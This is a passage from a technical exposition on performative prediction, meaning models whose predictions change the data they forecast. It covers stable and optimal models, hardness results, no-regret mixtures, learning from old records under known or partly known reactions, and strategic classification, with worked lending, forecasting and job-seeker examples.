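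No such shortcut is known for models with many parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard even when the factor is barely above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding one may take very long. The standard example is a maze of one-way corridors in which every room has at most one entrance and one exit. Someone who starts in a room with an exit but no entrance must eventually reach a dead end, because no corridor can lead back into a room already visited. But a short program can describe a maze with 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, far too many to walk through.

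A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class PPAD. This class includes finding the fixed points of Brouwer's theorem and finding Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in a game where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Most computer scientists doubt that fast algorithms for these problems exist, but nobody has proved that they don't.

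Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness by disguising a hard fixed-point problem as retraining. Let T be a continuous map whose fixed points are hard to find. When the institution deploys θ, let the data consist of the single point

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

with λ between 0 and 1. If the loss is ½‖θ − z‖², the best fit to the data is z itself, so a model is stable exactly when T(θ) = θ. If T changes by at most L times as much as its input, the sensitivity is at most 1 − λ + λL, and a small λ brings it as close to 1 as desired. A small λ also demands more precision. The gap between θ and z is only λ times the gap between θ and T(θ), so the stable model has to be correspondingly more exact to solve the original problem.

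The threshold therefore depends on how close to exactly stable the model has to be. For a tolerance of 0.001, their bound makes the problem hard if the factor can be as large as about 1.07, even for a quadratic loss and data that depend on the parameters through a linear formula plus a constant. They also give an efficient algorithm for cases where the factor exceeds 1 by no more than about the fourth power of the tolerance, so the problem does not become hard exactly at 1, where ordinary retraining starts to fail. They prove, without any unproven assumption, that every method needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. The hardness results concern the worst possible reactions, and a particular lender's applicants may react in a way that makes a stable model easy to find.

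### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness result by letting an institution draw a model at random from a collection each time it makes a prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower expected loss on the pooled data that the mixture induces. They prove that any no-regret learner produces a stable mixture for every distribution map, including those with jumps.

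A no-regret learner chooses a model θₜ in each round t and then receives a data point. Its regret is its total loss over T rounds minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and this must grow more slowly than T. The guarantee must hold for every sequence of data, even if an opponent picks each data point after seeing the model. People who react to a prediction can do no more harm than such an opponent, so the guarantee also holds when predictions change the data.

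The proof compares the deployed models with an arbitrary fixed model θ*. On the observed data points, the deployed models' average loss exceeds that of θ* by at most regret/T. Stability concerns expected losses. Each round's data point is a fresh draw from D(θₜ) after the learner has chosen θₜ, so the difference between the actual and expected loss has mean zero, and the regret/T bound also holds for expected losses. Averaging over rounds is the same as averaging over a mixture that picks each of the T models with equal probability, so this mixture is stable up to regret/T.

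An equal mixture of the forecasts 0 and 1 is not stable in the threshold example, where the outcome is 0 after a forecast above ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data alternates between these two forecasts, and each has a loss of 1. The pooled data are half zeros and half ones, and the fixed forecast ½ has a loss of only 0.25 on them.

Retraining behaves differently if the only change is that the institution keeps its old data and retrains on all outcomes collected so far. The forecast is then the average of all past outcomes, and from a start of 1 it moves to 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on. It converges to ½, and its loss approaches 0.25. No fixed forecast does better on the pooled data, so the mixture of these models becomes stable.

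This form of retraining is a no-regret learner whenever the loss is strongly convex and has bounded slopes. For squared loss and forecasts between 0 and 1, Farina and Perdomo's bound on the instability remaining after T rounds is (1 + ln T)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, gradient descent has a bound that shrinks more slowly, on the order of 1/√T. All the learners they discuss need a convex loss, so these bounds don't cover neural networks.

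A stable mixture also guarantees less than a stable model does. In the threshold example, every forecast drawn from the mixture is still off by about ½. A school that used a mixture would sometimes give identical pupils different forecasts, and possibly different support, depending on the draw.

The result extends to several institutions that react to shared data, such as competing navigation services. According to Farina and Perdomo, earlier work guaranteed convergence only if the square root of the sum of the services' squared factors is below 1. Three services with a factor of 0.5 each meet this condition because the value is 0.87, but four do not because the value is 1. If every service uses a no-regret learner, their joint history forms a stable mixture regardless of the number of services.

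The proof also works when the data depend on all earlier models, as in the patrol urn. The deployed models' average loss is then close to or below that of any fixed model on the same data. But this guarantee covers only the recorded data, so patrol models could meet it while the records drifted away from actual crime.

The number of deployments may matter more in practice than the amount of data. A platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs fewer releases because it repeatedly cuts the space of possible models in two. For a convex loss with d parameters and a tolerance η, it finds a stable mixture after about d·ln(1/η) deployments, up to constants and smaller factors. With d = 20 and η = 0.001,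 this is about 140 deployments, whereas a method that converges at a rate of 1/√T after T deployments would need on the order of a million. The paper also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required.

When the reaction is weak, the institution doesn't have to keep randomizing. Farina and Perdomo prove that averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model if the parameters are bounded, the loss is strongly convex and smooth, and εβ/γ is at most 1. This holds even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. Averaging does not work for the threshold example because its response jumps, and the models' average of ½ is not a stable forecast.

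## Is a stable model a good model, and can the best one be found?

When retraining no longer changes the bank's model, that model fits the data resulting from its deployment at least as well as any other model would. It may still not be the best model to deploy, because deploying a different one might produce data that are easier to predict.

### Comparing models on one distribution or on many

A model θ is performatively stable if

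Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every model θ′.

It is performatively optimal if

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every model θ′.

The conditions differ only in the data used to evaluate θ′, which describe borrowers as they behave under θ for stability and as they would behave if the bank deployed θ′ for optimality. In game theory, the optimum corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best choice for a player who moves first and anticipates the other side's response.

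The bank can test stability by fitting a new model to the data it already has and checking whether the new model does better than the current one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the bank can't test optimality this way, because these data generally don't show how borrowers would react to other models.

The stable model and the optimal one can differ even when the reaction is weak. In the coin example with μ and ε both 0.2, the stable model θ = 0.25 forecasts correctly and has a performative risk of 0.1875. Perdomo and colleagues calculate the optimum as μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. That model is overconfident, forecasting 0.833 for an outcome with probability 0.767, but its performative risk is lower, at 0.183, because its overconfidence makes the coin more predictable.

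### Learning and steering

Let φ be the model now in use and θ a model that might replace it. Adding and subtracting the risk of θ on today's data gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this identity to distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. Learning lowers Risk(θ, D(φ)) by fitting the present data better. Steering lowers the difference in brackets by moving the data to a distribution on which θ has lower risk. A video platform learns when it discovers what its visitors like, and steers when its recommendations push them towards habits that are easier to predict.

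In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the risk on the stable model's data from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The data then change in response, which lowers the risk by 0.0111, to 0.1833. No other model fits the stable model's data better, so any improvement on a stable model has to come from steering the data. An institution whose forecasts don't affect anyone can't steer, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a firm that has to accept the market price.

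### When the calibrated forecast is the worst

In the forecast example, R(q) = 0.5 + s(q − 0.5), and the expected loss is the sum of noise, R(1 − R), and miscalibration, (R − q)². Substituting R(q) gives

noise = 0.25 − s²(q − 0.5)²,
miscalibration = (1 − s)²(q − 0.5)²,
performative risk = 0.25 + (1 − 2s)(q − 0.5)².

With s = 0.6, retraining converges to q = 0.5. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but every other forecast has a lower risk:

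| Forecast q | Probability after the forecast | Noise | Miscalibration | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.236 | 0.006 | 0.242 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.218 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

A more extreme forecast makes the outcome more one-sided and so less noisy. The forecast is also further from the probability it produces, but this miscalibration increases the risk by less than the drop in noise reduces it. By symmetry, the forecast 0 also has a risk of 0.20.

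The optimum is not stable. If the forecaster publishes 1, the outcome occurs 80% of the time, so retraining changes the forecast to 0.8. This lowers the risk on the data already collected from 0.20 to 0.16, but publishing 0.8 lowers the outcome's probability to 0.68 and raises the risk to 0.232. Each further round of retraining raises the risk again, toward 0.25.

Whether a stable forecast is optimal depends on s. When s is below ½, miscalibration grows faster than noise falls as the forecast moves away from 0.5, so 0.5 is both stable and optimal. This includes all self-negating forecasts, for which s is negative. At s = ½, every forecast has a risk of 0.25. When s is between ½ and 1, retraining still converges to 0.5, but this is now the worst forecast. At s = 1, every forecast is correct and therefore stable, but the risk ranges from 0.25 at q = 0.5 to zero at q = 0 or 1.

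### Noise and limited capacity

This result requires noise. Suppose that once a model is in use, the features fully determine every outcome, that the loss is zero for a correct prediction and positive otherwise, and that the bank can choose any function as its model. Some function then predicts every outcome correctly on the data a stable model induces. The stable model does at least as well on these data, so its loss is zero. No model can have a negative loss, so the stable model is optimal.

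When outcomes are noisy, a stable model of unlimited capacity reaches the Bayes risk of the distribution it induces, but another model may induce a distribution with a lower Bayes risk.

Limited model capacity can also make the stable model differ from the optimal one, even without noise. Suppose a navigation service publishes a single forecast of θ minutes for two roads. A longer forecast moves drivers from the second road to the first, so trips take 10 + 0.5θ minutes on the first and 10 − 0.5θ on the second. The average is always 10, so θ = 10 is the stable forecast. Trips then take 15 and 5 minutes, and the average squared error is 25. The optimal forecast is 8, which gives trips of 14 and 6 minutes and an average squared error of 20. This forecast is too low on average, but its error is smaller because it makes the two trip times more alike.

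If the service could publish a separate forecast for each road, and each road's trip time depended only on its own forecast, forecasts of 20 and 6.7 minutes would both be exactly right. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a noisy version of this example, in which a larger forecast widens a normal distribution.

### How far apart can they be?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one are close if the reaction is weak enough. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data and is γ-strongly convex in the parameters. Let a be a stable model, b an optimal one and r the distance between them. Then

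r ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The proof compares the risks of a and b on D(a) and D(b). Since a is the best model on D(a), strong convexity implies that the risk of b on D(a) is at least (γ/2)r² higher than the risk of a. The risk of b on D(b) is no higher than the risk of a on D(a), so the risk of b is at least (γ/2)r² higher on D(a) than on D(b). But the two distributions are at most εr apart, so the risk of b can differ between them by at most Lεr. Hence (γ/2)r² ≤ Lεr, which gives the bound.

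The same inequalities show that a stable model's performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most Lεr − (γ/2)r², which is never larger than (Lε)²/(2γ). In the forecast example, L is 1, γ is 2 and ε is |s|. When s = 0.1, the stable forecast's risk is at most 0.0025 above the optimum. When s = 0.6, the limit is 0.09 and the actual difference is 0.05. The bound on the distance between the stable and best forecasts is then 0.6, which is uninformative because the stable forecast is 0.5 and no forecast between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from it.

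Miller and colleagues show that the difference in risk can be arbitrarily large. In one version of their example, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, the data consist of the single point z = 0.75θ, and θ can lie anywhere between −10 and 10. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is 0 at the stable model and −25 at either end of the range. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model, and a wider range of θ would make the difference larger. This is consistent with the bound of Perdomo and colleagues, because L is the largest possible value of |θ| and grows with the range.

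### Conditions for convex performative risk

If the performative risk is convex, an institution can find the optimum by making small changes that lower the risk, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. A convex loss doesn't guarantee that the performative risk is convex. Squared loss, for example, is convex in the forecast, but with s = 0.6 the performative risk peaks at a forecast of 0.5 and is lowest at the two ends of the range.

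Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β), where β is the smoothness of the loss, and a condition called mixture dominance holds. When a weighted average of any two models is deployed, mixture dominance requires that every fixed model's risk on the resulting data be no higher than its risk on a mixture, with the same weights, of the data the two models induce separately. For a yes-or-no outcome whose probability is a linear function of the parameters, the two risks are equal, so the condition holds for any loss.

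In the forecast example, β and γ are both 2, so the theorem requires |s| ≤ ½. This limit is exact for self-fulfilling forecasts, whose performative risk stops being convex above s = ½, but too strict for self-negating forecasts, whose risk is always convex. Retraining is guaranteed to converge below γ/β, which is 1 here and always twice the theorem's limit. Between the two values, retraining can reliably converge to the worst model, as it does here when s is between ½ and 1.

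The performative risk can be convex even when the reaction to predictions is strong. Miller and colleagues describe a forecast of a vote margin that shifts the actual margin by an amount linear in the model's parameters. The forecast error is then also linear in the parameters, so its square is convex however strongly voters react. Suppose the model predicts θ and the outcome is 3θ plus mean-zero noise of fixed variance. Retraining triples θ each round, moving it further from the optimum at 0. But the performative risk under squared loss is 4θ² plus a constant, so a method that measured this risk directly would find the optimum easily.

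Convexity doesn't make a stable model optimal either. In the coin example, ε is 0.2, well below the threshold of ½, but the stable and optimal models are 0.083 apart.

### Following the full slope

Retraining ignores part of the slope of the performative risk. A small change in q affects both the error on the present outcomes and the probability of those outcomes. In the forecast example the slope is therefore

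2(q − R) + s(1 − 2q).

With s = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the first term is 0.16. A forecaster who follows only this term lowers the forecast towards 0.5. The other term is −0.24, so the full slope is −0.08, and the forecaster should raise the forecast instead.

The other term contains s, which the forecaster doesn't know. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate s from past deployments using a method called performative gradient descent. The institution must know the general form of the data distribution, for example that it is normal with a fixed variance, but not how its mean depends on the model. It estimates the mean after each deployment, compares these estimates across recent models to see how the mean responds to the parameters, and then takes a step along the full slope. A model with p parameters requires comparisons with at least p earlier deployments.

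Suppose the forecaster published 0.70 and 0.72, and the outcome probabilities were 0.620 and 0.632. Dividing the change of 0.012 by 0.02 gives the correct value, s = 0.6. But if the probabilities are estimated from 10,000 outcomes per forecast, the estimate of s has a standard error of 0.34. Publishing 0.70 and 0.90 reduces the standard error to about 0.03. If R were curved, however, forecasts this far apart would give only its average slope between them. Izzo and colleagues' error bound contains the same trade-off, with one term growing with the step size and another growing as the steps shrink.

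Izzo and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that the performative risk is convex, and its main version covers only a model with one parameter and normally distributed data. All their experiments use synthetic data. Their method's loss was about 9% lower than that of repeated gradient descent on a simulated spam filter, and less than a tenth as large in a regression example. In another experiment, a seller sets the prices of five goods, and demand falls as prices rise. Their method found the best prices, but repeated gradient descent did not. An example with one good shows why retraining fails. Suppose average demand at price θ is 6 − θ and the price can't exceed 5. A seller who treats demand as fixed always chooses the highest price and earns 5, whereas a price of 3 would earn 9.

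These calculations assume that people react immediately. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) adapts the method to populations that adjust over time.

An institution that doesn't know the form of the distribution can estimate the slope by deploying slightly altered models and comparing their risks. According to Miller and colleagues, these derivative-free methods need on the order of d²/Δ² records to come within Δ of the lowest performative risk, where d is the number of parameters. With d = 20 and Δ = 0.01, this is about four million records, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also need the performative risk to be convex, or they may stop at a local minimum.

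### Ruling out models without deploying them

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, search for the optimum without assuming convexity. They start from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of many options and observes only that option's payoff. A bank observes more, because after deploying θ it has data from D(θ) and can compute the risk of every other model on that data. The only unknown is how much the data would change if it deployed the other model, and the sensitivity ε limits that change.

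Suppose a forecaster has published 0.5, has seen the outcome occur half the time, and knows that |s| is at most 0.2. On these data, a forecast of 0.8 would have a risk of 0.25 + 0.3² = 0.34. Publishing it would move the outcome probability by at most 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which can lower the risk by at most 0.06. Its performative risk would be at least 0.28, above the 0.25 already achieved. The same calculation rules out every forecast below 0.3 or above 0.7 after a single deployment. If the forecaster knew only that |s| is at most 0.6, the calculation would not rule out any forecasts.

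Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly deploys models that it has not yet ruled out. After T deployments, it finds a model whose performative risk exceeds the optimum by an amount on the order of

(Lε)^(d/(d + 2)) · T^(−1/(d + 2)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is at most the number of parameters, and it can be smaller if few models come close to the optimum. If Lε = 1, coming within 0.1 of the optimum takes about 1,000 deployments with d = 1 and about 10²² with d = 20. The bank must also know an upper limit on ε before it starts, and nothing in the data from a single model provides one.

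### Fitting a model of the response

Assumptions about how people react can greatly reduce the data needed to find the best model. Miller and colleagues consider data that shift by a linear function of the model's parameters. The institution deploys random models to estimate this function, deploys a neutral model to collect data without a shift, and finds the best model by simulation. This requires on the order of d/Δ records, or 2,000 when d = 20 and Δ = 0.01.

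They tested this approach on the lending simulation of Perdomo and colleagues. It converged after a few thousand records, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. However, the simulated applicants shift their features by the kind of linear function this approach assumes, so the test doesn't show how well it works when that assumption is wrong.

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, analyse that case. The institution deploys randomly chosen models, uses the results to fit a formula for the response, and then deploys the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. Let E be the largest error in predicted performative risk over all models. The chosen model's true risk is at most E above its predicted risk. Its predicted risk is no higher than that of the true optimum, which is at most E above the optimum's true risk. The chosen model's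 true risk is therefore at most 2E above the optimum's.

E comes from sampling error and from error in the formula itself. Sampling error typically shrinks like 1/√n with n records, so halving it takes four times as many records. By comparison, halving the error bound of Jagadeesan and colleagues with d = 20 takes about four million times as many deployments. More data do not reduce the part of E that comes from a wrong formula.

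In an example of Lin and Zrnic's, the outcome probability contains a squared term that the forecaster's formula leaves out. Suppose the true response to a forecast q is 0.5 + 0.1q + 0.3q², but the forecaster assumes 0.5 + bq. With unlimited data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fit is b = 0.325, and the results are as follows:

| Choice | Forecast | Probability after the forecast | Performative risk |
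|---|---|---|---|
| Stable forecast | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.194 |
| Best forecast according to the wrong formula | 0.964 | 0.875 | 0.117 |
| Best forecast according to the true response | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

Using the wrong formula loses only 0.017, while ignoring the reaction and retraining until the model is stable loses 0.094. The formula's largest error in performative risk is 0.075, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.15, much more than the actual 0.017.

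The guarantee is also weak when some people behave unpredictably. If a formula describes all but 5% of applicants correctly and the loss lies between 0 and 1, Lin and Zrnic's bound allows an excess risk of 0.2, before counting sampling error. Another drawback is that a bank using this method would have to lend to real applicants according to randomly chosen models. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) includes the same approach in a framework that also covers several institutions acting at once.

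### What the optimum does to the people it predicts

Neither stability nor optimality depends on whether the outcomes are good for anyone. Even an accurate forecast can be of little use. Perdomo showed in 2025 that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, at s = 0.6 the stable forecast of 0.5 is exactly right but leaves the outcome as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

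Minimizing performative risk can lead to worse outcomes than using a stable model. Suppose that when a lender publishes a default forecast of q for a group of borrowers, their default rate becomes R(q) = 0.25 + 0.6q. The stable forecast is 0.625, with a risk (expected squared loss) of 0.234. A forecast of 0 would reduce the default rate to 25% but have a higher risk, 0.25. A forecast of 1 would raise the default rate to 85% but have the lowest possible risk, 0.15. A lender that judged its forecasts only by squared loss would therefore do best by forecasting that everyone will default.

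Strategic classification can burden people who would have repaid anyway. If applicants can easily add a few points to their score, a lender that anticipates this raises its cut-off by the same amount. Creditworthy applicants near the old cut-off must then inflate their scores too, or be rejected. Researchers call the effort or expense this imposes on qualified applicants social burden. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, the standard assumption that applicants are perfectly rational leads to the decision rules with the highest social burden. If the lender assumes noisier reactions, the optimal rule is less strict.

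Miller and colleagues recommend that in social settings the loss function should balance accuracy against the model's effects on people. In the default example, the lender could add a penalty c for every default, so that a forecast's total loss is its performative risk plus c·R(q). The total loss is then 0.15 + 0.85c for a forecast of 1 and 0.25 + 0.25c for a forecast of 0. Forecasting 0 is better once c exceeds about 0.17, and no forecast between the two ever has a lower total loss than both. Above that threshold, the lender would publish a forecast that is 25 percentage points too low, because it leads to fewer defaults than a correct one.

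## How much can be learned from a finite sample when people react?

The methods described in the previous section for finding a good model all rely on deploying models to learn how people react. Before its first deployment, a bank has only old records, from people who had nothing to react to. In ordinary learning, the bound B shrinks as the bank collects more of these records. When people react to the model, more old records help only to the extent that the bank already knows what the reaction will be.

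### Old records and a known reaction

Kirev and colleagues study this situation for classifiers that predict 0 or 1. Let p be the probability of the outcome for a given person before deployment. Once a classifier is in use, the probability becomes

a₁p + a₂ if the classifier predicts 1,
a₃p + a₄ if it predicts 0.

The numbers a₁ to a₄ describe the reaction. If nobody reacts, a₁ and a₃ are 1, and a₂ and a₄ are 0.

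One of their examples is a classifier that predicts whether a patient's disease will progress. A pessimistic prediction causes stress, which makes progression more likely, while an optimistic one has no effect. For an effect of strength a, they set a₁ = 1 − a, a₂ = a, a₃ = 1 and a₄ = 0. Suppose a = 0.2 and a patient's disease would otherwise have progressed with probability 0.46. A pessimistic prediction raises the probability to 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 = 0.568.

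A prediction of progression is therefore wrong for 43.2% of such patients, and a prediction of remission for 46%. Ordinary training ignores the reaction and predicts remission whenever p is below 0.5. The most accurate classifier predicts progression when 0.8(1 − p) < p, or p above 0.444. It gains accuracy on patients between these two cut-offs only by steering, because its predictions make more of them get worse.

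The clinic can find this classifier from old records by changing the loss. For a record with outcome y, the corrected loss is

1 − a₂ − a₁y if the classifier predicts 1,
a₄ + a₃y if it predicts 0.

Each line is the probability of an error after the reaction, with y in place of p. Since y has mean p in the old data, the average corrected loss is an unbiased estimate of the performative risk. In the disease example, a missed progression still has a loss of 1, but a false alarm has a loss of 0.8, because the reaction makes a fifth of false alarms correct.

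The corrected loss always lies between 0 and 1, because the reaction must produce valid probabilities. For N candidate classifiers, the bound B therefore applies to it unchanged. For infinite classes of classifiers, Kirev and colleagues prove a similar bound that depends on how well the class can fit random labels.

Every PAC-learnable class therefore stays learnable under this reaction. A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if, for any tolerance and confidence level, some number of records is enough to come within that tolerance of the best classifier in the class with that confidence, whatever the distribution. Under this reaction, the best classifier is the performatively optimal one, and the learner can approach it without a trial deployment.

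A learnable problem can still have a high error. In another of their examples, a navigation service predicts whether a street will have heavy traffic. A prediction of heavy traffic multiplies its probability by a, and a prediction of light traffic raises the probability from p to p + b(1 − p). With a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and p = 0.5, heavy traffic occurs with probability 0.25 if the service predicts it, so that prediction is wrong 75% of the time. If the service predicts light traffic, heavy traffic occurs with probability 0.65, so the prediction is wrong 65% of the time. More records can't reduce the error below 65%, although this reaction makes the best classifier easier to find. In the bound of Kirev and colleagues, it reduces the weight on the complexity of the class by 30%.

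### When the reaction is only partly known

Suppose now that the learner knows only an interval for each of the four numbers, and that the interval lengths add up to u. A learner that uses the midpoints can come within about u of the lowest performative risk in the class, plus a sampling error that vanishes as n grows. Kirev and colleagues also prove that for every learning method, there is a distribution and a reaction within the intervals for which the method's performative risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at least u/4 with probability at least ½, however large n is.

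Their proof compares two possible worlds with identical old records. Suppose patients have p = 0.5 and an optimistic prediction has no effect. After a pessimistic prediction, a₂ is 0.2 and a₁ is between 0.4 and 0.8, so u is 0.4. The pessimistic prediction lowers the probability of progression to 0.4 if a₁ is 0.4, perhaps because patients take their treatment more seriously, and raises it to 0.6 if a₁ is 0.8.

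| World | Error if the clinic predicts progression | Error if it predicts remission |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| a₁ = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The wrong choice raises the error by 0.1, or u/4, in either world. The only information in the old records is that half of the patients got worse, so the method predicts progression with the same probability in both worlds. It must therefore make the wrong choice at least half the time in one of them.

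Unlike the limit in the no-free-lunch theorem for ordinary learning, this one remains however many records the clinic collects before the deployment, because those records contain no information about a₁. The lender who had seen only half of 2,000 types of applicant could solve the problem by collecting more records.

### Simulations and a more general reaction

Kirev and colleagues compared corrected training with ordinary training on synthetic data, credit records and Californian census data about income, using simulated reactions of varying strength. Both methods did about equally well when the reaction was weak, and corrected training did better as the reaction grew stronger. With very strong reactions, the accuracy of corrected training rose to as much as 100%, because the reaction determined the outcome. In the disease simulation with a = 1, for instance, every pessimistic prediction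 comes true, so a classifier that predicts progression for everyone is always right. The learner received the exact formula behind each simulated reaction, which a real clinic or bank would not have.

They also tested repeated retraining on the credit records, holding the features fixed and simulating new outcomes in each round. With one set of parameters, retraining reached the same classifier as corrected training. With a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 0.48 and a₄ = 0.52, it alternated between two classifiers.

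With these parameters, retraining cycles for borrowers with p below 0.625. A borrower whom the classifier expects to repay defaults with probability 0.48p + 0.52, which is always above ½, so the next classifier predicts default. The borrower then defaults with probability 0.8p, which is below ½, so the classifier after that predicts repayment again. Corrected training avoids the cycle by comparing the probability of error under each prediction, 1 − 0.8p for default and 0.48p + 0.52 for repayment. It predicts default whenever p exceeds 0.375.

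When reactions change features as well as outcomes, Kirev and colleagues use importance weighting, with a ratio of new to old probability that depends on the classifier. The method requires a limit M on the ratio that holds for every classifier in the class. It also requires that the ratio for each person depend only on the prediction for that person, a condition they added after a reviewer found an error in their proof. Travel times violate this condition when they depend on the predictions for other roads.

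Under these conditions too, every PAC-learnable class stays learnable if the learner knows the ratios. The bound is proportional to M, so the same guarantee takes 25 times as many records with M = 5 as with M = 1. M can be large even for a moderate reaction. In the disease example with a = 0.2, a pessimistic prediction raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.208, a ratio of about 21. The corrected loss doesn't have this problem, so it is better when the reaction only changes outcomes in the linear way described above.

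### Reactions in the sample and in the population

Rodemann and colleagues assume that the reaction has a limited sensitivity ε, and that the institution can count how many people in its sample change after seeing predictions. They don't assume any formula for the reaction. One of their examples is a navigation company that tests a new model on users in San Francisco before releasing it in the whole Bay Area. Only the sample reacts during the test, but the population reacts too once the model is released.

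Suppose only the sample reacts, and at most m of its n members change in each round. The company retrains on the changed sample and wants to know how well its T-th model would do on the original population. In simplified form, and measured with the Wasserstein-1 distance, their bound is

excess risk ≤ c₁·n^(−1/v) + c₂·(m/n)·(1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−2)) + c₃/√n.

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ don't depend on n, m or T, and v is the number of dimensions of the data. The first term reflects the distance between a random sample and the population. It shrinks slowly when v is large: halving it takes 16 times as many records when v = 4 and about a million times as many when v = 20. The last term reflects the error that usually comes with choosing from a rich class of models.

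The middle term comes from the reaction. It is absent for the first model, which the company trains before anyone reacts. For later models, it does not shrink as n grows if the same share of people react. Here r = ε(1 + A), where A measures how much the fitted model changes when the data move. If r is below 1, the sum stays bounded however often the company retrains. At r = 1 it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Requiring r < 1 is stricter than the condition for retraining to converge, because Rodemann and colleagues allow each round's data to depend on the previous round's data.

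When the whole population reacts, the institution also needs to know what share of people will change. Rodemann and colleagues estimate this share from the response rate in the sample, m/n, with a margin for sampling error. They assume that people outside the sample are as likely to react as those in it, but not that the two groups react in the same direction.

In the worst case, people in the sample change their behaviour in ways that make the model's predictions right, while people in the population change theirs in ways that make the predictions wrong. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of people in both the sample and the population, and then 3% of each group change their behaviour. If the changes in the sample turn wrong predictions into right ones, the sample error falls to 7%. If the changes in the population do the reverse, the population error rises to 13%. The company sees a three-point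 improvement in its test data, although the error it cares about has risen by three points. The gap between the sample and population errors is twice the response rate, and the corresponding term of the bound has a factor of 2 for the same reason.

This could happen if people who volunteer for a test trust the app more than other drivers do. It is much less likely if the company picks its test users at random, so the bound is probably too pessimistic for well-designed trials.

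Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. For example, a job centre that uses predictions to assign training may help more people by raising m, but this weakens the guarantee for its next model. They prove that the upper bound on the error grows with m. The actual error need not grow, and can even fall if the population reacts as the sample did.

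The same caution applies to their advice that an institution use the first model, trained before any reaction, and use later samples only to estimate how many people react. This approach gives the tightest bound when the direction of the reaction is unknown. But in the forecast example with s = 0.6, where the sample and the population react alike, retraining reduces miscalibration in every round.

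### The job-seeker study

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated their bounds with a 2% sample of German labour market records from 1975 to 2017. Employment agencies predict who is at risk of long-term unemployment and give these people priority for training. If the training works, it prevents some of the predicted unemployment, which makes the predictions self-negating.

The first calculation covers 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3.0%). The 95% upper limit for the population share is 3.1%. Rodemann and colleagues report with 95% confidence that a retrained logistic regression's loss on the original population exceeds its loss on the changed sample by at most about 0.3. They attribute 0.29 of this to the reaction and 0.01 to sampling.

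The loss here is logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that always forecasts 50% has a loss of 0.69, so a margin of 0.3 is wide. The records also contain no predictions, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 1,816 people changed in response to a prediction. Rodemann and colleagues therefore call the study an illustration rather than an application of their bounds.

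The second calculation uses data on 41,585 job seekers and simulates training them. A model ranks people by risk, and the agency trains between 1% and 50% of them, starting with those at highest risk. The simulation assumes that everyone who receives training finds a job. The bound on the gap between population loss and sample loss rises with the share of people trained.

However, the size of this bound is uninformative. With the paper's constants, the reaction term is 56 times the square root of the share of people trained, which is 5.6 at 1% and about 40 at 50%. Under the paper's limits on the features and weights, the loss of any single forecast can't exceed about 5.3. The bound therefore holds for every model the paper considers, whatever the data, and the calculation shows only how the guarantee changes with the number of people trained.

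### Applicants who change their features

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reviews more precise results for strategic classification. Suppose every applicant can raise her score by up to 0.1 and does so whenever it gets her a loan. A cut-off of 0.6 then accepts everyone with an original score of at least 0.5. The bank can therefore evaluate any cut-off on old, unmanipulated records by lowering it by 0.1. It needs no more records than usual, because each cut-off, once applicants react, has the same effect as another cut-off applied to the original scores.

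When there are several features and applicants value the loan differently, their reactions can turn a simple rule into a complicated one. The usual measure of the variety of a class of rules is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Podimata describes a strategic VC dimension, introduced by Sundaram and colleagues, which accounts for applicants' reactions and determines how many records the bank needs.

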